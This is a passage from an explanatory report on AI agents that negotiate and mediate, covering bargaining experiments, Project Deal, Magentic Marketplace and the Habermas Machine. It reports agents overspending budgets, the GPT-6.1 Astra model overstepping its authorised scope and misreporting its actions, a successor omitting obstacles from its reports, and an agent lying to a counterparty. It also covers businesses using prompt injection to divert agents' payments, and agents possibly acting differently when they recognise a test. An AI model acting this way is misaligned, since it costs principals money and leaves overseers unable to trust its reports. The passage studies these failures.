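Buyer agents also got smaller discounts when they had larger budgets, and the average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between some budgets. Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents stop pushing once the price is within budget. Part of the difference in discounts arises because a buyer with less than the retail price can only buy at a discount. But several models also paid more than the retail price when they had the money, often after the seller asked how much they could spend and then quoted that figure. The researchers report telling buyers to keep the budget private unless they had to reveal it, although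 the full prompt in their appendix lacks this instruction. A principal could protect against overpaying by giving the agent a lower limit, but agents overspent when their limits were low.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, but more capable ones still overstep their authority. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope or accurately report what it had done (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026). According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles and still respect its limits.

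OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that in OpenAI's own tests, the model behaved much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra in most respects but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. None of these tests involved bargaining, but they matter to anyone who delegates, because a principal who relies on the agent's own report may never learn that it overstepped.

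### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested delegation with real people and real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office each received a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each employee's answers became the prompt for their agent. The agents then advertised items, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting the employees.

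Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The deals from one of the all-Opus markets were real, but participants learned which market it was only after completing a survey. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

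Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But the agents made mistakes that a short conversation with the principal would have prevented. One judged its principal's taste well but bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another, while arranging for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog, falsely claimed to have been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic thinks the agent made this up because it was playing the part of a person online. The claim was harmless here, but in a serious negotiation the other side might rely on a false statement about the principal.

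Buyers and sellers both got better prices when the better model acted for them. Anthropic compared the prices of items that sold in more than one of the markets. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so each advantage was 12% to 13% of a typical sale price. In one case, the same broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus acted for the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

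Opus users also completed about two more deals each, a large difference given that the average participant in the real market took part in only about five. The agents chose which deals to make, so the price advantage may overstate Opus's skill at haggling. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus may have been better at finding eager buyers and sellers who would accept low prices.

Telling an agent to be tough did not noticeably help. Sellers who asked their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. Buyers who gave the same instruction paid no less than other buyers. People with a weak agent may not be able to make up for it with better instructions. In the MIT competition, too, the warmth and dominance of the prompts made little difference to the results.

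The participants were Anthropic employees who volunteered to trade small items with colleagues, using money the company provided. Nobody had much reason to cheat, and every agent ran on a Claude model. Agents that negotiate for rival companies will face harder opponents.

### The cost of a weaker agent

Zhu and colleagues measured the same disadvantage with more expensive goods. They used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and three older or smaller models as weak ones, and compared 39 cases in which every pairing had reached a deal:

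| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail price |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% |

Principals with a weak buyer paid 1% to 2% more than they would have with DeepSeek-R1, and principals with a weak seller received 7% to 14% less. These percentages refer to the sale price, although Stanford HAI describes the seller's loss as lost profit. The loss of profit is much greater. On a Toyota Camry in the dataset, with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated cost of $21,596, the dealer would make about $3,750 at the discount DeepSeek-R1 gave when negotiating against itself, but only about $715 at the discount GPT-3.5 gave.

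Weak buyers probably lost less because both sides knew the retail price, which gave even a poor negotiator a rough limit on what to pay. Sellers, whose costs were secret, had no similar protection. The used goods in Project Deal had no retail price, and using a weaker model cost buyers almost as much as it cost sellers. If this explanation is right, a weak agent is riskiest in negotiations over things that have no market price, such as a company's patents or a border.

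### Would the principal notice?

The employees in Project Deal rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals that Opus made and 4.06 for those that Haiku made. Participants also ranked their results from the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

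The ranking is weak evidence for that conclusion. With only 28 people, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time if nobody had a real preference. The ranking could also mean that many of them did notice, but some may have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars.

Still, these participants could compare four versions of the same market, while an ordinary customer sees only one. The bike's owner could not have known that $38 was a bad price. If people cannot tell good agents from bad ones by their results, they have little reason to switch, so competition between developers may improve agents less than it improves products whose faults are obvious.

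### Choosing among many sellers

A customer's agent usually has to find a seller before it can bargain. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft researchers, simulated the whole process with up to 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and building contractors in another. A customer's agent searches a directory and messages businesses to ask about prices and anything else missing from the listing, such as parking. The businesses' agents reply with priced proposals, and the customer's agent pays for one.

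Each customer wants particular items and amenities. The agent's score is

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a meal that costs $20 on average, at a restaurant with outdoor seating. An agent that buys such a meal for $18 scores 40 − 18 = 22, but an agent that pays $18 at a restaurant without outdoor seating scores −18.

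When the program gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total. They did worse when they had to find businesses themselves with a basic word search, but the leading models still did better than a rule that picks the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignores amenities, so asking questions was worthwhile.

Agents did worse when they saw more options. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, total utility in the restaurant market fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its figure may understate its ability. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses did not reliably lead to better choices.

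Haste may explain part of this decline. In a separate test, agents accepted the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues report that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although the smallest advantage, when GPT-4.1 chose a contractor, was 4.5-fold. Customers lost nothing if the competing businesses were identical, as they were in a related test of search order, but an agent that pays before a second offer arrives cannot check whether they are. In a real market, businesses would learn to reply faster instead of lowering their prices. A rule that the agent must collect several proposals before paying might help, and would be easy to enforce in software.

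Some businesses also tried to manipulate the agents through their descriptions. They claimed awards they had not won, invented reviews or warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, hiding text in ordinary content so that an agent would mistake it for an instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, though the most forceful injections had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were much more vulnerable, and injections often diverted all their payments to the manipulative business. The businesses in this experiment never adjusted their tactics, but a real fraudster would keep trying new wordings until one worked.

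### What high stakes would require

Software outside the model can enforce some limits. A payment system that refuses any charge above $500 would have stopped the iPhone purchase. It would not have stopped the duplicate snowboard, and it cannot block a bad price that is within the limit. Many of the most important instructions in a merger or a treaty, such as protecting a company's reputation, cannot be expressed as a number.

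A ten-minute interview is enough for an agent to sell ping-pong balls, but to follow instructions like these it would have to ask its principal far more, both before and during the talks. Project Deal deliberately did not let agents consult their principals during the talks, and Anthropic says it does not recommend deploying agents that way. An agent's developers would have to show that it can tell which decisions are its own to make, because it would save its principal little work if it asked too often and would overstep its authority if it asked too rarely.

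Bansal and colleagues suggest that people keep control of important transactions and let agents assist them. Human approval would catch many visible mistakes, but Project Deal suggests that it may not catch a bad price. The person who approves a deal needs something to compare it with. They could copy Anthropic's method and have several different models negotiate the same case in simulation before the real talks, or they could test the agent on cases where the best outcome is known, as in Magentic Marketplace. The principal should also be able to read the full record of the negotiation, since the agent's summary may leave out what went wrong.

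Both sides might agree to use equally capable agents. Using the same model would remove the gap that Zhu and colleagues measured, but it would not guarantee an even split. In Liang and Xu's experiment, Qwen models reached uneven deals with their own copies. The parties would first have to test the model in both roles, and each would need a way to check that the other was using it.

An error rate that is tolerable in shopping, where buyers can return most purchases, may be far too high elsewhere. At o3's rate, an agent would go over budget two or three times in every hundred negotiations like those in the experiment. A country that made such an error usually could not take back a concession once its rival had accepted it. Jiaxin Pei, one of Zhu's co-authors, told Stanford HAI that he would not trust an AI to negotiate even his next car purchase. He advises people to use shopping agents to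 find information but make the decision themselves, which for now is also sensible advice for parties with much more to lose.

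## Can AI help people reach agreement?

People can make the decision themselves and use AI only to look for terms they could all accept, rather than delegate the negotiation to it. Researchers at Google DeepMind built such a system for political disagreements and called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), published in the journal Science, reports their tests of it.

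### How the Habermas Machine works

The participants never talk to each other. A group of about five people gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each person has five minutes to write a private paragraph giving their opinion and reasons. A language model then drafts 16 statements that the whole group might endorse. A second, smaller model, trained on rankings by earlier participants, uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner.

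The program repeats this simulated election to produce several winners. The real participants rank these, and the same voting rule picks the top statement. Each participant then writes a private critique of that statement, and the program uses the critiques to draft revised statements, which the participants also rank. Finally, each participant chooses between the original winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

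The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares statements two at a time. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are discussing the voting age, and the first model has drafted three statements:

- X: Lower the voting age to 16 for all elections.
- Y: Lower it to 16 for local elections, and review the change after five years.
- Z: Keep it at 18, and teach more politics in schools.

The second model predicts these rankings:

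| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | X | Y | Z |
| **Ben** | Z | Y | X |
| **Cleo** | Y | X | Z |

Each statement is one person's favourite, so counting first choices gives a three-way tie. But Ben and Cleo prefer Y to X, and Ana and Cleo prefer Y to Z, so Y beats each of the others by two to one. A statement that beats all the others wins. If the victories form a circle and no statement beats all the others, the Schulze method gives the narrowest victories the least weight. Ben might write in his critique that a review is pointless unless it can reverse the change, and the machine could add a clause that says when the age would go back to 18.

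A wrong prediction can change the outcome. If the second model misread Cleo's paragraph and predicted that she would rank the statements X, Y, Z, then X would beat both of the others and win, even though Ben likes it least. Participants can correct some of these mistakes when they vote, but they cannot vote for a draft they never see. A later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to win people's endorsement. Both models were versions of Chinchilla, which dates from 2022. The small one still did its job better than the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro did without special training, so a newer general-purpose model will not necessarily be a better mediator.

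### Better than a human mediator?

The experiments took place in 2023 and involved 5,734 adults in the UK, most of them recruited through an online research platform. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators had some training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Each group then compared the mediator's statement with one from the machine. Neither statement had gone through a round of critiques.

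Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's in 56% of comparisons. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer on average, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of the group's opinions and no better at including the minority view.

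The machine's lead over the amateur mediators was modest, and a professional mediator might well have done better. The researchers consider speed and scale more important than outperforming people. The machine produced a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

The critiques improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred whichever statement came last, so the researchers had another 50 groups compare revisions that used their critiques with revisions that ignored them. These groups ranked the revisions that used their critiques higher.

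### Did the groups agree more?

Participants also rated their own position on each question before and after the session. The researchers measured agreement within a group as

group agreement = | % who agree − % who disagree |

A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, a split of four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. These were the average changes in three sets of groups that used the machine and in one that did not:

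| Groups | Change in agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Habermas Machine, first set | +8.6 |
| Habermas Machine, second set | +9.3 |
| Habermas Machine, third set | +5.9 |
| Read and rated each other's opinions, no mediator | −0.5 |

When one person in a five-person group moves from the minority to the majority, the group's score rises by 40 points, so an average rise of 8 points is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. The share of unanimous groups in the first set rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In surveys after each question, participants said they had moved closer to the group's view 30% of the time and had not changed their view 60% of the time.

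The increase in agreement may have little to do with AI. The researchers found a similar increase when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, and they suggest that mediation itself may be the cause. The comparison groups read each other's opinions but did not discuss them, so the experiment does not show whether the machine reduces division more than an ordinary conversation would.

Support grew more often for the majority's side (in 29% to 32% of discussions) than for the minority's (20% to 26%). But the wording of the statements did not favour the majority. The researchers used software to place each opinion and statement on a scale from "disagree" to "agree", and estimated how much the minority's opinions influenced the wording. Minorities made up 29% of participants on average and had 29% of the influence on the first statements, which rose to 36% after the critiques. The estimates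 show no sign that the machine ignored dissenters, although the scale is crude, since it explains only 41% of the variation in the positions people reported.

The last test was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions. Agreement increased by a similar amount. Opinion across the whole assembly also shifted on five questions, though the evidence for three of these shifts was marginal. Support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

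Shifts like these could mean the machine was pushing people in a particular direction. The researchers checked whether groups moved further towards "agree" when their statements leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the statements could have influenced people in ways the scale does not capture. Unlike real assemblies, this one also did not hear from experts.

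All this evidence comes from the machine's developers. A brief literature search found no independent replication and no field trial in which a group used the machine to make a real decision, although either may exist. In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues still list its real-world performance as an open question.

### Larger groups and maps of opinion

So far the machine has been useful only in groups of up to five, where a human mediator is still a realistic alternative. The 2026 essay proposes a way to reach a thousand people. Organisers would divide them into 100 tables of ten, find a statement for each table, combine the statements within ten clusters of tables, and then combine the ten results into one. Participants could inspect the statements at every level, whereas it would be hard to check whether a single summary of a thousand opinions had omitted or invented any. The essay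 warns that a statement written to please a very large group may have little content. Nobody appears to have tested the proposal.

Polis, an older online platform, uses a different method for large groups. Participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. The software then groups people who vote alike and, as *Toward building deliberative digital media* describes, maps where the groups agree and disagree. Suppose 60 of 100 participants want to keep the voting age at 18 and the other 40 want to lower it, but nearly everyone in both groups wants more politics taught in schools. Polis would show two groups that disagree about the voting age but agree about teaching more politics.

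A map like this shows where people disagree and does not depend on a model's guess about what they would accept. However, votes on single sentences reveal little about people's reasons, and somebody still has to turn the map into a proposal. Polis could first find the common ground, and a mediator like the Habermas Machine could then draft the proposal.

AI can also improve a political conversation without bringing the two sides' views closer. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial in which an AI assistant suggested wordings to one person in an online argument. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views. Neither changed their position on the policy. Better conversations may be as useful as a joint statement for people who have to live together despite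 a disagreement.

### Agents that deliberate for people

The Habermas Machine saves the mediator time, but participants still have to read, write and vote. On Habermolt, a public website, agents do that work for them. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes the site's first 140 deliberations, which involved 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

An agent first interviews its principal and saves what it learns in a written memory. It then checks the open deliberations on a schedule and joins those where it judges that it knows the principal's views well enough. For each deliberation it joins, it writes an opinion on the principal's behalf, ranks the candidate statements, and may add a statement of its own. The Schulze method combines the rankings to determine the winning statement. The principal can correct anything the agent has written, and the website emails each principal an action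 to review once a week.

The agents' opinions were suspiciously similar. Low and colleagues scored the similarity of opinions within each deliberation, with 1 meaning identical. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, and those that followed an interview on the specific topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same words. Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive. The agents may have filled gaps in what they knew with the underlying model's views. If so, agreement among a hundred people's agents would partly reflect the model's views instead of the people's. The comparison is tentative because only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and the people who completed one may have had more distinctive views to begin with.

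Principals rarely intervened. Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents ran on the website's own software ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked. Project Deal also raised doubts about whether people notice when an agent serves them badly. A correction changes only what the agent writes afterward, so earlier opinions stay wrong unless the principal finds and fixes each one.

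The winning statements tended to be vague. Low and colleagues compared Habermolt's method with nine others on ten deliberations, using two language models as judges. Each judge decided whether a statement represented an agent's principal better than a baseline statement did, and rated how actionable it was from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy). The table shows Habermolt's method and a single model that was told to be specific:

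| Method | Preferred to baseline, GPT-5.4-mini | Preferred to baseline, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Actionable, GPT-5.4-mini | Actionable, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One model, told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement cannot be both highly representative and highly actionable, because naming who must do what by when will lose some people's support. GPT-5.4-mini's judgments fit this conclusion well, but Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the specific statements almost as representative as the less specific ones and much more actionable, so the trade-off may be smaller than it looks. The researchers did not ask the principals, whose opinion matters most.

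### Is agreement the right goal?

Several critics think the Habermas Machine is built on a mistaken view of what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández (*Towards Automating Deliberation?*, 2025) argues that it puts too much weight on agreement, keeps participants apart, and reduces them to producing and rating opinions. Volpe (*Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, 2025) accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but sees problems with the kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and with whose moral views it includes. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation.

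On this view, people deliberate to test their reasons against each other's, and agreement is valuable only if it results from that testing. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) adds, drawing on the critics' work, that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. A group that argued for an hour and still disagreed might understand the problem better than one that endorsed a well-written paragraph.

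The developers reply that common ground does not have to mean a shared opinion. In the 2026 essay, they suggest that a statement could record what a group agrees on and what it still disputes, which the group could use as an agenda for its next meeting. They also describe the machine's statements as proposals that people can reject. They concede that keeping people apart may prevent trust and empathy from developing, though it also spares them the pressure to conform.

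This is a good answer to the objection that the machine must hide disagreement, but it mostly describes what such a system could do. The researchers trained this one to write statements that people would endorse, so it will spell out a dispute only if participants like statements that do so.

Critics also object that designers make political choices out of sight, such as which questions a group discusses. Tessler and colleagues had a language model generate 10,000 questions from 175 examples they had written, and kept about 5,500 after removing those likely to provoke offensive comments and some others. Palomo Hernández objects that this lets the AI system define the political agenda. The filtering may also have excluded some of the most bitter disputes from the experiments. The problem extends beyond DeepMind. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed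 ten OpenAI-funded projects on public participation in AI and found that they shared several mostly unstated assumptions.

The developers reply that some of these choices are easier to inspect in their system than in a human mediator's head. The voting rule is explicit, and a group that wanted to protect minorities could adopt a different one. They also suggest letting people see and correct their predicted rankings, which matters because the predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. Zaghouani would go further by linking each clause of a statement to the opinions behind it and letting participants challenge clauses that misrepresent their views. These ideas are sensible, but there are no test results for them so far, and they leave open who should choose the questions.

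Some people may refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it. They had not seen what an AI mediator produces, and seeing it might change their minds. The British participants knew that an algorithm wrote the statements and mostly liked them, but they had already agreed to take part in a study.

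### From citizens to rivals

Tessler and colleagues list contract agreement and diplomatic negotiations among the possible uses of their machine. The 2026 essay, however, calls multilateral negotiation a more speculative use and suggests that AI might handle only the first phase, leaving the details of high-stakes agreements to existing methods.

The caution is justified, because participants in these experiments gave up nothing by endorsing a statement. Members of the citizens' assembly who came to favour a smaller prison population did not have to decide which prisoners to release, and none of them would lose an election over it. They had no power to carry out the policy and did not promise to support it later. Two governments that agree to limit their weapons do give something up, and each has to worry that the other will cheat. The machine does nothing to prevent cheating. The contracts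 in *CoopEval* prevented it only because a program enforced them.

Rivals also have more reason to mislead a mediator. The machine takes people's opinions at face value, which is reasonable when they gain little by lying. But a government that could accept inspections might claim that it never would, hoping to get a draft without them. The machine's revision process might reward such a claim, since critiques gave minorities more influence than their share of the group. The developers acknowledge that they do not know how strategic participants would behave, or whether people would deliberate in good faith when the stakes are real.

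The voting rule is another obstacle. Statement Y won in the example because two of the three people preferred it to each alternative. If Ben were a government that preferred the present law to Y, he would refuse to sign, but the simulated election has no "no deal" option unless one of the drafts happens to describe it. With only two parties, the rule can barely choose at all, because the vote is tied whenever they disagree about which of two drafts is better. The rule can eliminate a draft that both sides like less than another, but it can't settle which of the remaining drafts divides the surplus best, and that division is usually what the parties are fighting about.

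An AI mediator could still help rivals draft agreements. Negotiators often need wording that every side can defend at home, and an AI that produces a dozen versions in seconds and revises them after private objections could save them time. Researchers could test whether it also brings rivals closer to a deal, using much smaller stakes than a treaty. They could give groups real money to divide or a real budget to spend, let each member veto the result, and compare the AI with a professional mediator.

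## How far do the results carry beyond the experiments?

Most of the experiments differ from the negotiations that AI coordination tools would have to handle. For example, the people who used the Habermas Machine lost nothing by endorsing a statement. Some of these differences make agents look worse than they would be in practice, and others make them look better.

### Few runs

GPT-4o's survival rate of 53.3% in GovSim, the best of any model in 2024, means that its groups survived 8 runs out of 15. A model with a true survival rate of 40% or 65% could easily have done the same. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% interval, which comes from a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. One common version, the Wilson interval, is

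[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. These are the intervals for some of the GovSim results:

| Result | Runs survived | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all scenarios | 8 of 15 | 30% to 75% |
| Claude 3 Opus, all scenarios | 7 of 15 | 25% to 70% |
| GPT-4o, fishery only | 5 of 5 | 57% to 100% |
| GPT-4o, pasture only | 1 of 5 | 4% to 62% |
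| Any model that never survived | 0 of 15 | 0% to 20% |

Claude 3 Opus may match or beat GPT-4o, but both are clearly better than the models that never survived. Even a model with a perfect score in five runs could still fail four times in ten.

The formula for the interval assumes that the runs are independent and all have the same chance of success. GPT-4o did much better in the fishery than on the pasture, so its runs did not all have the same chance. An average over three scenarios predicts the result in a fourth poorly, so the uncertainty about a new setting is greater than the interval suggests.

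Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, estimate that about 20 runs are enough to measure a model's average behaviour in simple games. A yes-or-no outcome such as survival needs more, because ten successes in 20 runs give a confidence interval from 30% to 70%, and narrowing it to 10 percentage points either way takes nearly 100 runs. Chance can make any model's result too low or too high, but the top-ranked model's result tends to be too high.

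### Wording and famous games

Changing the story around a game can change how agents play, even if the payoffs stay the same. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that models cooperate about 31 percentage points more when a prompt describes sharing between friends than when it describes business. The estimate is rough because it relies on rates reconstructed from earlier publications, for three models and four games. It is consistent with GPT-4o-mini's results in two mathematically identical games, where it emptied the lake but succeeded with the rubbish in the shared house.

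Changes in style seem to matter less than changes in meaning. When Kumar and colleagues rewrote numbered rules as ordinary prose, average behaviour moved by less than 1% of the distance between selfish play and the group's best outcome. Translation had a larger effect in one case. When Curvo and colleagues gave agents the fishery instructions in Japanese, DeepSeek-V3's groups, which were among the best at fishing, still lasted all year, but their catch fell from 119 tons per agent to 86.

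*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) varies both the story around a Prisoner's Dilemma and the way the prompt records earlier rounds, and argues that researchers should check for the effects of such changes before drawing conclusions. Wording can bias results in either direction, but a company's instructions to its purchasing agent will probably sound more like business than friendship. Results from friendly prompts are therefore likely to overstate how much agents would cooperate in commerce.

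Models' training data also contains a great deal about the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models cooperated almost every time when the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", whatever the payoffs. Renaming the options "Circle" and "Square" made play erratic in all four models tested. Real choices seldom come with the label "cooperate", so high cooperation rates under the usual names overstate how often models would cooperate outside the experiments. Affonso's survey avoided this problem by labelling the options with neutral letters.

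### Copies and scorekeepers

Most of the experiments used self-play. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tests whether agents treat similar partners better. It uses one-off dilemmas from *CoopEval* and adds a statement about how similar the partner is to the agent. It reports that such statements can induce cooperation. The researchers had to revise the statement several times because models interpreted "similar" in different ways.

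Self-play results probably overstate how well agents would do in a market with many different agents. In GovSim's mixed groups, for example, a single GPT-4o-mini agent was enough to ruin a lake that four GPT-4-turbo agents could manage. The bias is not universal, however, since GPT-5.2 signalled worse when it knew that its partner was a copy of itself.

Scoring mistakes can be as large as the effects that researchers want to measure. Albayaydh and Zhao first found that one model reached agreement in 70% of free conversations. After they fixed a fault in the software that detected agreements and ran the test again, the rate was 90%. They then read the three remaining failures and found that two were real agreements the software had missed, so the true rate was about 97%. Another fault made a truthful bidder look dishonest, because the software recorded the first number in its answer instead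 of its bid.

Language models that act as judges also make mistakes. Kumar and colleagues had models from OpenAI and Google grade the same scientific reports. The two judges' grades correlated at 0.88 for quality but only 0.59 for accuracy, even though the researchers knew the right answers. Judging whether a player kept a promise in Diplomacy is harder. Judges' errors could raise or lower the measured results, and two judges may agree because they share a bias.

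### Awareness, stakes and enforcement

Most of the prompts describe a game with points, so an agent can easily recognise that it is being tested. It might then behave better than usual, in which case the results would overstate how cooperative agents are elsewhere, or it might treat the situation as a contest and try to win, in which case they would understate it. The size of this effect in cooperation games is still unclear, but researchers could measure it by hiding the same dilemma inside an ordinary work task.

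The points in these games also have no real value. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied a game's payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the relative incentives unchanged. Cooperation still changed, rising in some models and falling in others. The size of the change also differed between languages, but the Arabic and Chinese prompts worded the goal differently, so language may not be the cause.

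Large numbers in a prompt are not real stakes. Real stakes may change an agent's behaviour less than a person's, because the agent has no money of its own to lose even in a real deal. But they would certainly change what other people do. A supplier with a million dollars to gain has good reason to spend weeks searching for a message that makes the buyer's agent overpay, so experiments without such opponents overestimate how well agents would do in real deals.

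The perfect enforcement of contracts in *CoopEval* also makes the results too hopeful, and probably by more than any of the other shortcuts.

### Models that are already out of date

Research on language models quickly becomes outdated. The MIT bargaining competition's results, for example, appeared about two years after the model it used. Such results usually underestimate current models' skills in areas that have since improved, such as calculating a sustainable catch or rejecting a contract that loses money.

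The results may not understate models' willingness to cooperate. In Affonso's survey, willingness rose with newer models from one developer and fell with newer models from another. A newer model could therefore be better at working out what cooperation requires but less willing to cooperate.

### Unfamiliar partners

Agents in a real market will meet partners and situations that their developers did not foresee. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested how agents handle such partners and situations. The Concordia contest was held in 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and 25 teams submitted agents. All the agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so the teams competed on the software around it, such as memory and planning steps.

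Agents wrote in ordinary language what they wanted to do, and a program called the game master determined what happened. The five kinds of setting were friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and reality-show contestants playing short dilemmas.

The teams had two months to practise on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the agents in 14 new ones, with partners the teams had not seen. In some scenarios, copies of the submitted agent were in the majority and had to keep cooperation going. In others, the agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the group's habits. A few included uncooperative partners, to test whether the agents could be exploited.

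The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). The average was close to 0.9 in one scenario and below 0.5 in most. Only five agents did significantly better than a standard baseline agent.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower where the labels included persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The effects of these skills are hard to separate, because four of the five settings required persuasion. Some agents also lost track of their goals or became selfish, which Smith and colleagues often attribute to the underlying model.

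The top five agents then played each other and the baseline. The agent previously ranked first finished last, below even the baseline, and the one ranked fourth won. An agent's ranking can evidently depend heavily on which agents it plays.

The low scores probably understate what current agents can do, since Gemma 2 9B was small even for 2024 and sometimes produced meaningless output. The gap between practice and test scores is more worrying. Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios, perhaps because the participants had tuned them too closely to those scenarios. If so, good results on any published set of games may overstate how well agents would do in new situations.

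### From games to teamwork

Kumar and colleagues tested directly whether a model's behaviour in games predicts how well it does on a team. They had 41 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters play six games against copies of themselves. Four were versions of the common-pool, public goods and collective-risk games. In the fifth, the weakest-link game, everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort anyone chooses. In the sixth, the O-ring game, workers draw on a shared pool to improve the quality of their work, and one poor contribution can ruin the whole product.

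Copies of each model then carried out scientific projects in four teams, which prepared the data, built a predictive model, evaluated it and wrote a report. The teams shared one budget. The data were artificial, so the researchers knew what a good report should find. They ran 17,388 projects, and GPT-5.4-mini graded the reports.

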